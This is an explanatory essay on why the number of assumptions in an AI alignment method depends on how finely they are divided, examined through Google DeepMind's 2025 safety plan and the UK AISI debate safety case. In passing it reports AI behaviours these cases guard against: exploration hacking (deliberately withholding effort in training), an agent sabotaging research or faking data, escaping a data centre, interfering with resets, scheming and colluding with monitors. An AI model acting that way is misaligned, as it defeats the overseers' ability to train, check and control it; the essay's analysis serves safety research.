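# Counting the Assumptions of an Alignment Method: Why the Number Depends on How They Are Divided

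## What it means to count a method's assumptions

An alignment method is a procedure for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, such as training it on human ratings of its answers. Researchers have proposed many others, often for future systems whose work people could no longer check unaided. Each method rests on assumptions that nobody has yet verified, for instance that human raters can recognize a good answer. People choosing between methods often count these assumptions and tend to favor the method with fewer. But the count depends partly on how the writer divides the assumptions. One writer may list three where another lists nine, even though both describe the same method with the same weaknesses.

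### Premises, assumptions and the long "and"

A safety argument is the reasoning from stated premises to the conclusion that a system is safe enough. A premise is any statement that the reasoning uses on the way. Suppose a company wants a chatbot that answers questions about medicines truthfully. Its method is to have pharmacists rate the chatbot's answers and to train the chatbot towards the answers they approve. The safety argument has three premises:

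1. The pharmacists would approve an answer only if it is true.
2. By the end of training, the chatbot gives only answers that the pharmacists would approve.
3. If the chatbot gives only such answers at the end of training, it goes on doing so after release.

The conclusion is that the chatbot gives only true answers after release. The three premises together entail this conclusion, meaning that it cannot be false if they are all true. Without the premise about the pharmacists' judgement, the entailment fails, because a chatbot could get full marks from pharmacists who are wrong about a dose. It also fails if either of the other two premises is removed.

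Because the argument needs all three assumptions, a reader can join them with "and" into a single sentence, called a conjunction. The conjunction is true exactly when all three assumptions are true, so it is equivalent to the list, and the same conclusion follows from it.

An assumption is a premise that nobody has established. If the company tested its pharmacists thoroughly and found them reliable, the premise about them would remain in the argument but would no longer be an assumption. Engineers use the word a little more narrowly. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement" in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which covers a diagram language for laying out safety arguments. Lists of assumptions in AI safety also include claims that their authors would gladly support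 but cannot yet.

An essential assumption is one whose falsity would break the safety argument. The company may also be assuming that its pharmacists can rate a thousand answers a day. If they cannot, training takes longer but the chatbot is no less truthful, so that assumption matters to the budget and is not essential to safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) contains the same distinction. A safety case is a safety argument written out as a structured document of claims and evidence for one system in one setting. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge decides who was right, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The version of debate in the paper requires "stability", meaning that small changes in the input probabilities do not change the result of the computation. Where stability fails, the procedure returns no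 answer, which makes it less useful, but Buhl and colleagues say that safety does not directly require stability. They nevertheless give stability its own box in the diagram of the safety argument, with the supporting evidence still blank. Counting the boxes therefore gives a different total from counting the essential assumptions.

A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety fails. For example, if the pharmacists turn out to be fallible, the chatbot may still be truthful, but the company has lost its reason for thinking so.

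Not every safety argument needs all of its assumptions to hold. The company could add a separate safeguard, such as a filter that blocks any answer a reliable drug database does not confirm, and the conclusion would then hold if either line of argument held. The list of assumptions would grow, but no single one would be essential. Similarly, Buhl and colleagues suggest that several independent arguments might add up to a decent safety case even if each has flaws. The safer plan can therefore have the longer list, and a count makes sense only for premises that the argument needs jointly.

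### Where the preference for few assumptions comes from

The preference for fewer assumptions came into AI safety largely from computer security. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated it in a 2017 fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. Coral, a security professional, tells Amber, a philanthropist, that a system's security rests on a story about why the system is safe. That story should be as solid as possible, which implies "resting the story on as few assumptions as possible". While an ordinary programmer imagines attacks and blocks them, Coral's ideal programmer looks for assumptions the design could do without. For example, a system that stores only one-way hashes of its users' passwords no longer has to assume that nobody will read the password file.

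In an aside from the fiction, Yudkowsky recalls being told that a growing AI system was unlikely to gain power very fast overnight. He replied that a safe design should not depend on the speed. The system should measure its own improvement and, if that exceeds a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer has checked it. This removes the assumption that improvement will be slow but adds two others, that the measurement is accurate and that the suspension works, so a simple count rises from one to two. Yudkowsky admits that the system might not work as intended and calls that "a better problem to worry about", which is a judgement about the quality of the assumptions.

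Coral qualifies this advice by saying that two true assumptions are better than one false one, "so simplicity isn't everything". Both parts of her advice can be right. If three independent assumptions each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 73%, and for ten such assumptions it is about 35%. But two independent assumptions at 95% each have about a 90% chance of both being true, which is better than a single assumption at 80%.

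*Security Mindset*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong last edited in 2022, condenses the advice into three criteria for a good positive argument that a system is secure. The argument has as few assumptions as possible, "because each assumption is an additional chance to be wrong"; each assumption is individually very certain; and the conclusion is a meaningful guarantee. A weaker guarantee can require fewer assumptions, so two counts are comparable only if the two arguments reach roughly the same conclusion.

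A separate argument in this tradition favors simple mechanisms. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page on an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, illustrates it with the Enigma cipher machine. Enigma's designers added a reflecting wheel, which made the encryption more complicated but also meant that the machine never encoded a letter as itself, and codebreakers exploited that. The page concludes that schemes with many moving parts are harder to understand well enough to tell whether they work. This is a good reason to prefer simple designs, but it concerns the number of parts, and a machine with few parts can still depend on many assumptions about the world.

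### Three uses of a count

People count assumptions to rank rival methods, track progress on one method, and find where an argument may fail. The count has to meet quite different requirements for each use.

The most ambitious use of a count is to rank methods, preferring the one with the shorter list of assumptions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes an AI system that predicts without a stake in the outcome, and its full safety argument has "four ingredients". The debate proposal of Buhl and colleagues rests on four key claims. This tie means very little because the two arguments cover different things. The predictor argument covers only misalignment in the predictor itself, not human misuse or honest mistakes caused by lack of data. The debate argument concerns an AI research agent inside a company that might sabotage its work, in a setting that can absorb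 some errors. The items also differ in kind. One of the predictor's four ingredients is an algebraic bound, which is settled by proof, and another is a ban on certain training signals, which developers can choose to obey.

In a comment on SatvikBeri's *Examples of Mitigating Assumption Risk* (2017), alex_hhr describes a dispute in evolutionary biology over a method's assumptions. Joseph Felsenstein inferred family trees of species from DNA with a method that assumed a statistical model of how sequences change. Critics preferred an older method, which picks the tree that needs the fewest changes, because it assumed no model. Felsenstein then showed that, for one tree of four species, the older method converges on the wrong answer as the data grow. The older method therefore also relied on an assumption, that nature does not produce trees like that one. The commenter concludes that the range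 of cases in which a method gives correct results matters more than the number of assumptions its users write down.

Tracking progress requires less, since the conclusion stays the same and one team can keep dividing its list in the same way. SatvikBeri distinguishes two ways to remove an assumption from such a list. People can gather evidence about whether it holds, or they can redesign the system so that it no longer matters. Buhl and colleagues likewise present their open problems as work that would turn the sketch into a compelling argument. But the count can stay the same even when the assumptions change. In older forms of debate, a dishonest debater could win with an argument whose flaw neither side had the computing power to find. Buhl and colleagues believe that a new form of debate avoids this, which they call substantial progress if it holds up. The new form requires stability,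 however, so one assumption replaces another and the count doesn't change, although a failure of stability threatens usefulness more than safety.

The list also has to stay up to date, because nobody can track progress on a list written once, at release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on alignment safety cases for rarely treating them as established safety engineering does, as documents that accompany a system through its whole life.

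A reader looking for where an argument may fail needs a complete list of its assumptions, divided into pieces small enough to check, and hardly needs their number. Bishop and Armstrong (2005), in *Uncovering Assumptions in Information Security*, describe students who analyse a firewall protecting a company's file servers. Most spot the first assumption. A few realise that the protection also depends on the vendors having built the firewall and the servers correctly. The subtlest assumption is that all traffic between the internal machines and the outside passes through the firewall, which is false if a single employee uses a modem. A student who stopped early would list the fewest assumptions and understand the system least.

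In MIRI's dialogue, Coral recommends the same exercise, which is to write down the safety story, ask whether it includes all the empirical assumptions, and ask whether you believe them. She starts from "Nobody can guess the password" and asks why anyone should think so. The answer is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as unpredictable as fifty coin tosses) and that no attacker makes more than a trillion guesses. She then replaces the limit on guesses with three assumptions, that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, that the attacker gives up within a month, and that he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. At one guess per second on each connection, a month's attack comes to about 0.8 trillion guesses, against roughly 1,100 trillion possible passwords. One assumption has become four, and every step made the argument easier to check. Together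 the four are also a stronger claim than the original, because an attacker with 400,000 connections and one hour would violate the connection limit but almost certainly still fail to guess a password.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the published safety policies of AI companies, partly on whether they clearly outline the assumptions essential to their safeguards. It faults one policy for acknowledging that safety cases need many assumptions without spelling them out, and it suggests candidates, such as the absence of collusion between an AI system and the AI that monitors it. A company that took this advice would list more assumptions without making any new ones. That would improve its grade on this criterion but lower its place in any ranking that favors plans with fewer listed assumptions.

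### Splitting and merging

A family is choosing between camping and renting a cabin for the weekend, and prefers the plan with fewer assumptions. Camping assumes that it will stay dry all weekend. Renting assumes that the cabin is free on Saturday and that it is free on Sunday. Camping has one assumption and renting has two, so the family would choose camping. If the camping assumption is split into "dry on Saturday" and "dry on Sunday", the plans tie. If it is split by hour, camping has 48 assumptions and the family would choose the cabin, even though the weather forecast is the same.

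Granularity is how finely someone divides a body of assumptions into separate items. Splitting replaces one assumption with several that are jointly equivalent to it, and merging replaces several with one equivalent assumption. Both leave the long "and" sentence equivalent to what it was, so the same conclusions follow from the list and the plan fails in the same circumstances. Coral's password example is close to splitting but not a pure case, because her four beliefs together imply more than the belief she began with.

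Professional practice does not settle how finely to divide assumptions either. SCSC gives an example of a common step, which divides the claim that a system is safe into three claims, one for each sub-system, and notes that neighbouring claims need not be divided to the same depth. In its worked example of an industrial press, the claim that a safety cage surrounds the drive belts needs no further division, but the claim that the press halts if someone tampers with the cage needs further argument. The guidance also warns against citing large numbers of individual tests where a general reference to the test results would do. This is sensible advice for making an argument easy to follow, but it gives no unit for counting assumptions. The standard's own examples include, as a single assumption, that the engineers have identified every credible hazard.

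Rewriting the assumptions also brings two items on LessWrong's list into conflict, the number of assumptions and how certain each one is. Merging three independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, leaves a single assumption that is about 73% likely. The wiki has no rule for weighing the smaller number against the lower certainty.

The pharmacists' argument has three assumptions as written. The company could split the one about the pharmacists' judgement into four, covering doses, side effects, interactions and everything else, and have six. A competitor using the same method could list a single assumption, that the rating process works as intended, but explaining what that means would require the same three assumptions. A buyer who chose the shorter list would pick the competitor only because it had said less about the same chatbot.

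## Two alignment documents counted at several levels of detail

The assumptions in a real alignment document can be divided as freely as those in an invented example, and a single document sometimes divides them in more than one way. Two publications from the spring of 2025 show this well because they state their assumptions more carefully than most: Google DeepMind's plan for keeping advanced AI safe, and the debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

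### Google DeepMind's plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) describes how Google DeepMind means to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) from severely harming humanity. The AGI they consider matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They concentrate on two risks: misuse, where a user directs the system to do harm, and misalignment, where the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. They call the paper a roadmap, and it contains no finished safety argument, but they state the beliefs on which the plan rests and, for several of them, what would happen if the belief were wrong.

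The extended abstract lists four "background assumptions". The first is that AI capabilities have no ceiling at the human level. The second is that powerful systems may arrive by 2030, although the date is highly uncertain. The third is that AI systems that do research may speed up AI research in a runaway loop. The fourth is that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps so long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

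Section 3 of the same paper lists "five core assumptions", four of which match those in the abstract. The additional one, listed first, is that the current paradigm continues, meaning that developers keep improving AI by scaling up computation and data, by learning and search, and by finding more efficient algorithms.

The only trace of this assumption in the abstract's four items is the opening phrase of the first, "Under the current paradigm (broadly interpreted)", which introduces the claim that the authors see no fundamental blocker at the human level. Strictly, the phrase does not assert that the paradigm will continue, but limits the claim to the case where it does. Earlier in the abstract, the authors also limit their scope to foundation models (large general-purpose models) that gain their capabilities through gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step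 during training. A limit on scope can serve much of the purpose of an assumption without adding to the assumption count.

A sixth assumption is in neither list. In Section 2.1, on how the plan applies to particular risks, Shah and colleagues say that they rely on dangerous capabilities arising in "frontier AI models produced by centralized development". Their defence against misuse puts safeguards on the model and on access to it. If a dangerous capability came instead from several components working together, each easy to reproduce, a bad actor could rebuild any one of them without its safeguards, and protecting it would achieve nothing. They introduce this assumption with "for example", so they do not claim to have named every one of its kind. Other candidates include their view that distant risks can acceptably be deferred as long as safety research accelerates alongside capabilities,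 and their warning that safeguards at one company do little against misuse if other developers fail to follow, because an adversary can switch to a less secure system.

Filan's podcast interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, published in July 2025, covers the five core assumptions under four headings, because acceleration and continuity share one. Albanie co-authored the paper and contributed mostly to its section on assumptions. The abstract also has four, but because it leaves out the paradigm as a separate item.

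It makes sense to merge the two assumptions because together they create requirements that neither creates alone. Filan asked how DeepMind could test its safeguards step by step if capabilities grew smoothly with research effort while research effort itself exploded. Albanie answered that the tests would come closer and closer together, that AI systems would do much of the safety work, and that development would have to stop if DeepMind could no longer be confident in the safeguards. The plan must therefore be able to measure research ability accurately, automate safety research and halt in time. Neither of the paper's lists includes any of these requirements.

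Shah and colleagues write that all five core assumptions "underpin" their approach, but some of them could be false without making anyone less safe.

"No human ceiling" is a precaution. If AI capabilities stopped at the level of the best humans, DeepMind would have prepared for systems that never came. Acceleration is also a precaution, since without it developers would have more time to react. The assumption about timelines is an admission of ignorance, and it would be false if someone knew the date. If that date were far off, the plan's measures would still work, but by emphasizing ones that developers can apply at short notice, DeepMind would have set aside slower research that might bring greater safety benefits.

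Continuity is essential because Shah and colleagues' plan tests safeguards on one generation of systems to prepare for the next, and a large jump would leave nothing to test them on. They write that if AI went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. Centralized development is essential to the defence against misuse, but much less so to the work on misalignment.

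Shah and colleagues say that the paradigm assumption could fail if progress within the paradigm slowed to a crawl or if a new paradigm replaced it. In the first case, they write, their approach would "fail relatively gracefully", because dangerous systems would not arrive by the routes they describe. In the second, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach. If the assumption is split into these two parts, only the second matters much to safety.

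| Assumption | Extended abstract | Section 3 | Interview headings | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm continues | Qualifier inside "no human ceiling" | 1st | Own heading | New paradigm: plan breaks. Stalled progress: plan loses relevance |
| No human ceiling | 1st | 2nd | Own heading | Plan is more cautious than necessary |
| Uncertain timelines | 2nd | 3rd | Own heading | Slower research may have deserved more effort |
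| Possible acceleration | 3rd | 4th | Shares a heading with continuity | Developers have more time |
| Approximate continuity | 4th | 5th | Shares a heading with acceleration | Plan breaks |
| Centralized development | Absent | Absent (appears in Section 2.1) | Absent | Defence against misuse breaks |
| **Total** | **4** | **5** | **4** | |

By this test, three of the six are at least partly essential, but the abstract lists only one of these, continuity, separately. The blogger thezvi also singles out continuity in *On Google's Safety Plan* and finds it "scary as all hell". He calls it the "fifth assumption", though the passage he quotes comes fourth in the abstract.

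At a finer level of detail, Shah and colleagues support their five assumptions with 18 numbered claims, six of them for the paradigm alone. These claims should not be counted as assumptions, because they are reasons for believing the assumptions, and an assumption can still be true if one of the reasons for it is wrong. For example, their fifth claim about the paradigm is that continued progress will reduce the incentive to invest in alternatives. They acknowledge that rising costs would make a cheaper alternative more attractive. Even if that counterargument were right, the paradigm might still continue.

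Continuity, however, does divide into parts. The authors can tolerate sudden gains in capability if they are not too large, frequent or general. Each condition needs its own evidence. On size, they searched the literature and found only a few cases where a model went from chance to above 90% on a task, including two that involved roughly ten times more training computation. On generality, they cite work in which researchers extrapolated combined benchmark scores through a tenfold increase in computation with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Someone monitoring the assumption needs this level of detail because a jump on one narrow task calls for a different response than a general jump.

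Albanie said that writing the five-item list helped the team ask what circumstances would force them to abandon parts of the approach. A list for that purpose should be short enough to keep in mind, and it has to include the assumption about the paradigm. The abstract's four assumptions are probably enough for a newcomer who wants to know what kind of future DeepMind is planning for.

### The debate safety case

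Debate is meant for training AI systems whose answers people cannot reliably check. Two systems argue, and a judge decides which has won. In this safety case, the judge is a model that simulates human judgement. Ideally the judge would consider every argument and every chain of replies, but this tree of arguments is far too large. The debaters therefore follow a single path through it, narrowing to one disputed sub-problem after another, and the judge rules only on the last. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about who is better even though it follows only one path among all possible moves. They have in mind a version called prover-estimator debate, in which one debater, Alice, breaks her answer down into subclaims and the other, Bob, assigns a probability to each. They hope that training brings the two to an equilibrium, where neither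 could gain by changing its own policy, and that both are honest at that equilibrium.

The company's research agent works in an offline data centre for, say, twelve hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Debate training continues for as long as the agent is in use. The danger the paper covers in most depth is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking data.

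In their introduction Buhl and colleagues name a "low-stakes assumption", that a small number of bad decisions can cause only a small amount of damage in this setting. They then list three further "key assumptions":

- Exploration guarantees. A debater might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies that would earn high reward, so that training never reinforces them. This is called exploration hacking. An exploration guarantee is evidence that the system is not passing up substantial reward in this way. One idea for obtaining it is to freeze Alice and go on training Bob against her. If her reward does not fall much, she was probably not holding back.
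- No obfuscated arguments. A debater must not be able to win with a false argument whose flaw is too costly for either side to find.
- Good human input. The human judgements that the judge simulates must reward correct answers reliably enough.

The second of these includes stability, because the new form of debate needs it to avoid obfuscated arguments. Without stability, moving Bob's estimate for one subclaim from 70% to 72% could change the final answer from yes to no. So the introduction has three key assumptions, four if low stakes is included, or five if stability is also counted separately.

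A few lines later come the four key claims that a developer would have to defend:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. Close to an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. This fraction stays small while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. With so few errors, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

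The four assumptions and the four claims do not match one to one. Exploration guarantees support the first claim, the other two assumptions support the second, and low stakes corresponds to the fourth. The third claim has no counterpart among the assumptions. The claims are better for checking whether the reasoning holds together, because the conclusion follows from them. Researchers can use the assumptions to see which problems are open.

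Buhl and colleagues then develop the key claims in a diagram, where each claim either divides into subclaims or rests directly on evidence. The text contains 27 numbered claims. Two are preliminaries about a second copy of the system, an "oracle" that answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Two more are side-claims that a division into subclaims is complete. The other 23 make up the main argument.

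Twenty-three is still a poor count of the assumptions, because eight of these claims are made up of others on the list, so their content is counted more than once. Removing those eight leaves 15 lowest-level claims.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Key assumptions, as listed | 3 |
| Key assumptions and low stakes | 4 |
| The same, with stability as a separate item | 5 |
| Key claims | 4 |
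| Lowest-level claims of the main argument | 15 |
| Lowest-level claims and the two side-claims on completeness | 17 |
| All claims of the main argument, without side-claims | 23 |
| All numbered claims | 27 |

Nine of the 15 lowest-level claims belong to the four assumptions of the introduction. Exploration guarantees account for one, and obfuscated arguments for two because of stability. Good human input also accounts for two, one about the human judgements and one about the simulation of them. Low stakes accounts for four. The remaining six claims are not in the introduction's list of assumptions, even in merged form:

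- An efficient pair of debaters at equilibrium exists.
- Training has settled.
- The company's training method can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time.
- Exploration hacking is the main thing that could prevent this.
- The exhaustive debate that the training imitates is structured in a way that leads to the truth.
- Continued training keeps the error rate steady while the system is in use.

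Someone who looked for weak points only in the introduction would miss these six, two of which have already drawn objections. When UK AISI published the safety case on a discussion forum, one commenter argued that good human input is not enough, because it is unclear whether even an ideal, exhaustive debate would find the truth in the cases that matter. He also doubted that developers could tell when training had settled, since he expected debaters to keep improving with more training. As evidence that training has settled, Buhl and colleagues propose diminishing returns from further training and outputs that look at least roughly reasonable.

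The same commenter's main objection concerns exploration hacking, which remains a single item at every level of detail. He thinks a complete solution would make the AI reveal anything it knows that people could verify, such as a password that nobody would find by trial and error, and that achieving this is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. If he is right, most of the difficulty lies in a single item, which is one of three in the introduction and one of 15 at the lowest level. He was discussing a solution that works in the worst case, and he thinks that handling some cases at some levels of capability is quite feasible.

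How finely the authors divided each part also reflects where they spent their effort. They consider sabotaged research, malicious code and escape from the data centre as ways for the agent to do serious harm. They divide the first into two subclaims and leave the other two whole "for simplicity". Dividing those in the same way would raise the number of lowest-level claims from 15 to 17. In the forum discussion, one of the authors called the low-stakes part the weakest. He said the team had spent less time on it because they ultimately want an argument for high-stakes settings, where that part would look quite different. A part with few subclaims may therefore be one that nobody has worked out in detail.

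Buhl and colleagues also number twelve "defeaters", possibilities that would undermine the evidence if they were true. One is that the agent interferes with the data centre reset. The safety case depends on each defeater being false or harmless, so counting them as assumptions too would raise the total from 17 to 29.

The two side-claims on completeness are easy to overlook. One is that the three ways of doing harm are all the relevant ones, which is supported by threat modelling with expert input. The other is that one part of the second key claim, that the exhaustive debate gives true answers to most questions, has no weak points beyond the three the authors examine (the structure of the debate, the human input and stability). Its support is that testers have tried hard enough to find others. In the authors' notation, a division into subclaims needs such a side-claim unless the subclaims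 logically imply the claim above them. The authors also leave it out where the subclaims do not quite imply that claim but "could be rephrased to do so". Some premises about completeness are therefore unwritten, which is a problem for any rule for dividing assumptions.

Two of the evidence boxes are blank: the one for stability and the one for the claim that exploration hacking is the main obstacle, which the authors call "mostly a hunch". The box for exploration guarantees also marks a gap, although it is filled in. Its entry is the guarantees themselves, and the authors say that they do not know how to get them and that this is "a major gap". A reviewer has to work at the lowest level, because evidence attaches to claims there, and has to read what each box contains as well as note which are blank.

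### Changes since 2025

DeepMind's five assumptions still seem to be current. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, recommend the 2025 paper as still the best place to read their team's overall vision. A Google DeepMind (2026) report published a month earlier discusses four potential pathways from AGI to systems more capable than large organizations of humans. One is a paradigm shift, which would make the first core assumption false. In another, such systems emerge from large collectives of AI agents. This comes close to the case that worried Shah and colleagues in Section 2.1, although a single company could run such a collective. The report does not contradict the 2025 plan, which leaves superintelligence to later work, but it suggests that the paradigm assumption is safer for the next few years than for the period after AGI.

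AISI does not appear to have published a new list either, but its researchers have divided the old one in other ways. The forum version opens with a formula in which debate, exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input together ensure that training rewards the right behavior. Adding online training, which is not among the introduction's assumptions, then makes the system's actual behavior good enough in low-stakes settings. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk by one of the co-authors, stability is the assumption that avoids obfuscated arguments, and convergence of training amounts to blocking exploration hacking. The safety case has separate claims for convergence and exploration hacking.

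One item has changed in substance. In the forum discussion, another commenter worried that debates would confront the simulated judges with questions unlike any people had considered before. An AISI researcher replied that the team was looking for forms of debate that assume only that humans are right most of the time on a natural range of questions. If a new class of questions differed too much from this range, the system would report that it is uncertain. This assumption is weaker than good human input across all the questions judges might face, but it still takes up one line, so the number stays the same. The system may also decline to answer questions on which people need its advice, and the researcher conceded that this could make the method uncompetitive.

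It is less clear whether AI laboratories in 2026 list the assumptions of their own safety cases and risk reports. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave half marks on this point to a policy that referred readers to other work for its assumptions, and suggested spelling them out in an appendix. It also suggested several assumptions that a second policy might have discussed, including that the people who test the safeguards are skilled enough and that an AI system's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reaches its answers.

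*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a safety case meant to show that a model cannot scheme, that is, covertly pursue its own aims, well enough to cause severe harm. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a release decision, which is stricter than the one a research paper would normally face. They found weaknesses in its assumptions about human oversight, including the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. To dispute that claim, they cite the 2024 CrowdStrike incident, in which a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world. They write that access to a privileged pathway and the failure of ordinary controls were what mattered there. They also found defeaters that showed the case to be incomplete, and concluded that they could assess neither the remaining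 risk nor how much confidence the case deserved.

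## The case that a bare count tells us nothing

The totals for Google DeepMind's plan ran from four to six, and those for the debate safety case from three to 29. A sceptic about counting thinks that dividing the documents more carefully would not settle these totals, because there is no proper division to find. On this view the number of assumptions, like the number of sentences, depends on how somebody wrote the document, and a reader learns nothing from it about how much the method takes for granted.

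The sceptic argues that logically equivalent lists assume the same thing, so a measure of how much a method assumes should give them the same score. This condition is hard to reject, but a count can give equivalent lists different scores, and the obvious repairs don't help much.

### Merging and splitting without limit

Merging assumptions is easier than splitting them, because "and" turns any finite list into one assumption, as it did with the pharmacists' three. Logicians do this routinely. For example, *Generalizations of the Los-Tarski Preservation Theorem*, a 2013 paper in mathematical logic, follows the convention that a finite set of axioms is the same as the single sentence joining them. Forbidding the word "and" would not prevent merging, because "the cabin is free all weekend" merges Saturday and Sunday, and "every condition in the appendix holds" merges as many conditions as the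 appendix contains.

Splitting works on any assumption at all, including one that looks indivisible. Take an assumption A and an unrelated claim C, which could be true or false if A were false. Then A is equivalent to this pair:

- A or C
- A or not-C

If A is true, both lines are true. If A is false, the lines reduce to C and not-C, one of which must be false. So both lines are true exactly when A is.

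Suppose A is the assumption that the pharmacists would approve an answer only if it is true, and C is the claim that it will rain in Lisbon on the day of release. The company can replace A with two assumptions, "A or C" and "A or not C". The safety argument needs both, but each is weaker than A. For example, "A or C" is true if the pharmacists are careless but it rains. This split works only if C could be either true or false when A is false. If C were "some pharmacist makes mistakes", it would be true whenever A was false, so "A or C" would always be true and "A or not C" would be equivalent to A.

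A writer can split the assumption that the pharmacists are reliable into more than two. If someone will roll a die on release day, the writer can list six assumptions: "the pharmacists are reliable or the die does not show one", the same for two, and so on up to six. If the pharmacists are unreliable, whichever number comes up makes one of the six false. The six together are therefore equivalent to the original assumption, and a die with a thousand faces would give a thousand. A writer can also change every item on a list without changing what it assumes. In logical theories, as *Enumeration Reducibility in Closure Spaces with Applications to Logic and Algebra* (2015) records, any finite set of axioms has an equivalent finite set that shares no axiom with it.

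### The demand for independent parts

A defender of counting can reply that these are not separate assumptions, because separate assumptions should be able to fail both individually and together. The two Lisbon halves can never both be false, because it will either rain there or not.

This is a stronger demand than the one logicians usually make. They call a set of axioms independent if none of them follows from the rest. The standard proof constructs, for each axiom, a model in which that axiom fails and the others hold. *On Tarski's axiomatic foundations of the calculus of relations* (2016) does this for ten of Alfred Tarski's axioms. The Lisbon halves pass this test, because when the pharmacists are unreliable, only the rain half fails if Lisbon is dry and only the other half fails if it rains. The six die assumptions pass too. *Every set of first-order formulas is equivalent to an independent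 set* (2011) includes a proof of Reznikoff's theorem, by which a writer can always find an equivalent list that passes. But the single assumption, the two halves and the six die assumptions are all equivalent and all pass, so the usual test does not determine how many assumptions there are.

The defender therefore has to insist on full logical independence, where every combination of true and false is possible. The sceptic can meet that demand too, by replacing the rain, which had two values, with something that has three. Suppose a traffic light outside the pharmacy shows exactly one of red, amber and green. The company now writes "the pharmacists are reliable or the light is green" and "the pharmacists are reliable or the light is red".

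| Situation | Reliable or green | Reliable or red |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists reliable, any colour | True | True |
| Unreliable, light red | False | True |
| Unreliable, light green | True | False |
| Unreliable, light amber | False | False |

All four combinations occur, so the two parts are logically independent. Both are true only when the pharmacists are reliable, so together they are equivalent to the original assumption. The amber light makes the parts independent by supplying the case in which both are false.

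In general, an assumption A splits into n logically independent parts if it can be false in at least 2ⁿ − 1 distinguishable ways. Three ways are enough for two parts, and seven for three. To prove this, we use the fact that there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty selections of n parts. We sort the situations in which A is false into that many groups and label each group with a different non-empty selection. We then define part k to be false in exactly the groups whose label includes k, and true everywhere else.

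The parts are jointly equivalent to A. If A is true, every part is true. If A is false, the situation belongs to a group whose label contains at least one part, and that part is false. The parts are also logically independent. All of them are true in any situation where A is true. For any selection of one or more parts, those parts are false and the rest are true in any situation from the group labeled with that selection.

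Splitting A into n independent parts requires at least 2ⁿ − 1 ways for A to be false, because there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations in which at least one part is false, and each needs its own situation. Requiring independence therefore limits the number of parts, but a writer can raise the limit by drawing more distinctions among the ways A can be false. If we distinguish the day of the week on which the pharmacists prove unreliable, A has seven ways of being false, enough for three independent assumptions. If we instead distinguish the results of twenty coin tosses, A has 1,048,576 ways of being false, one more than twenty independent assumptions require.

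It is fair to object that the parts involving a traffic light are contrived. But this objection relies on relevance, which is a different standard from independence, so it needs a rule for deciding which parts are admissible. One candidate rule bars "A or C" as a part of A, and it belongs to the search for a canonical decomposition. Relevant distinctions can also produce large counts. If the chatbot answers questions about 500 medicines, "the pharmacists would approve only true answers" splits into 500 assumptions, one for each medicine. These are logically independent because the pharmacists could be wrong about any combination of the medicines, and a company that wanted to test its pharmacists might have a good reason to list them that way.

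### Whether there is a finest division

If the number of possible situations is finite, we can avoid the choice by dividing as far as possible and counting the parts. Each part then excludes exactly one situation. "The cabin is free all weekend" excludes three, so it divides into "it is not booked for Saturday alone", "it is not booked for Sunday alone" and "it is not booked for both days". None of these divides further. For example, any claim weaker than "it is not booked for both days" would allow a booking for both days, and two claims that both allow that cannot jointly exclude it.

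The finest division is definite, but it violates the requirement that the parts be independent. The cabin can be in at most one of the three situations, so at most one of the three parts can be false. The same claim can be divided into at most two logically independent parts, such as "free on Saturday" and "free on Sunday". For a claim that excludes 1,023 situations, the finest division has 1,023 parts, while a division into independent parts has at most ten.

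Algebra has a similar result. *Characteristic Formulas 50 Years Later (An Algebraic Account)* (2014) concerns families of structures defined by a set of equations. If a family is locally finite, meaning that every structure built from finitely many elements is finite, then under one further condition each smaller family inside it has an independent set of defining equations that do not break down further, and that set is essentially unique. Finiteness matters because it limits the available distinctions.

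If situations can be distinguished without limit, an assumption has no finest division. The cabin might be booked for both days by a family of three or a family of four, at one minute past ten or two minutes past. Each detail splits one excluded situation into two, and so one part of the assumption into two, and more details can always be added. The same is true of assumptions about AI systems. "No obfuscated arguments", one of the debate safety case's assumptions, excludes bad arguments on any question, of any length and in any wording, and nobody has a complete list of those. A writer could choose a list, but the count would then depend on that choice.

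### Reversing a ranking

Now take two alignment methods, X and Y, where the assumptions of each could fail in at least three distinguishable ways, as is true of practically every real method. Each method's developers can merge its assumptions into one or state them as two logically independent assumptions.

Suppose methods X and Y can each be written as one assumption or as an equivalent list of two. X has the lower count if it is written as one and Y as two, and Y has the lower count if the forms are swapped, though neither method has changed. The size of the gap can be changed in the same way. A reader who knows only that X has fewer assumptions than Y therefore cannot tell whether X assumes less or its list combines more into each assumption.

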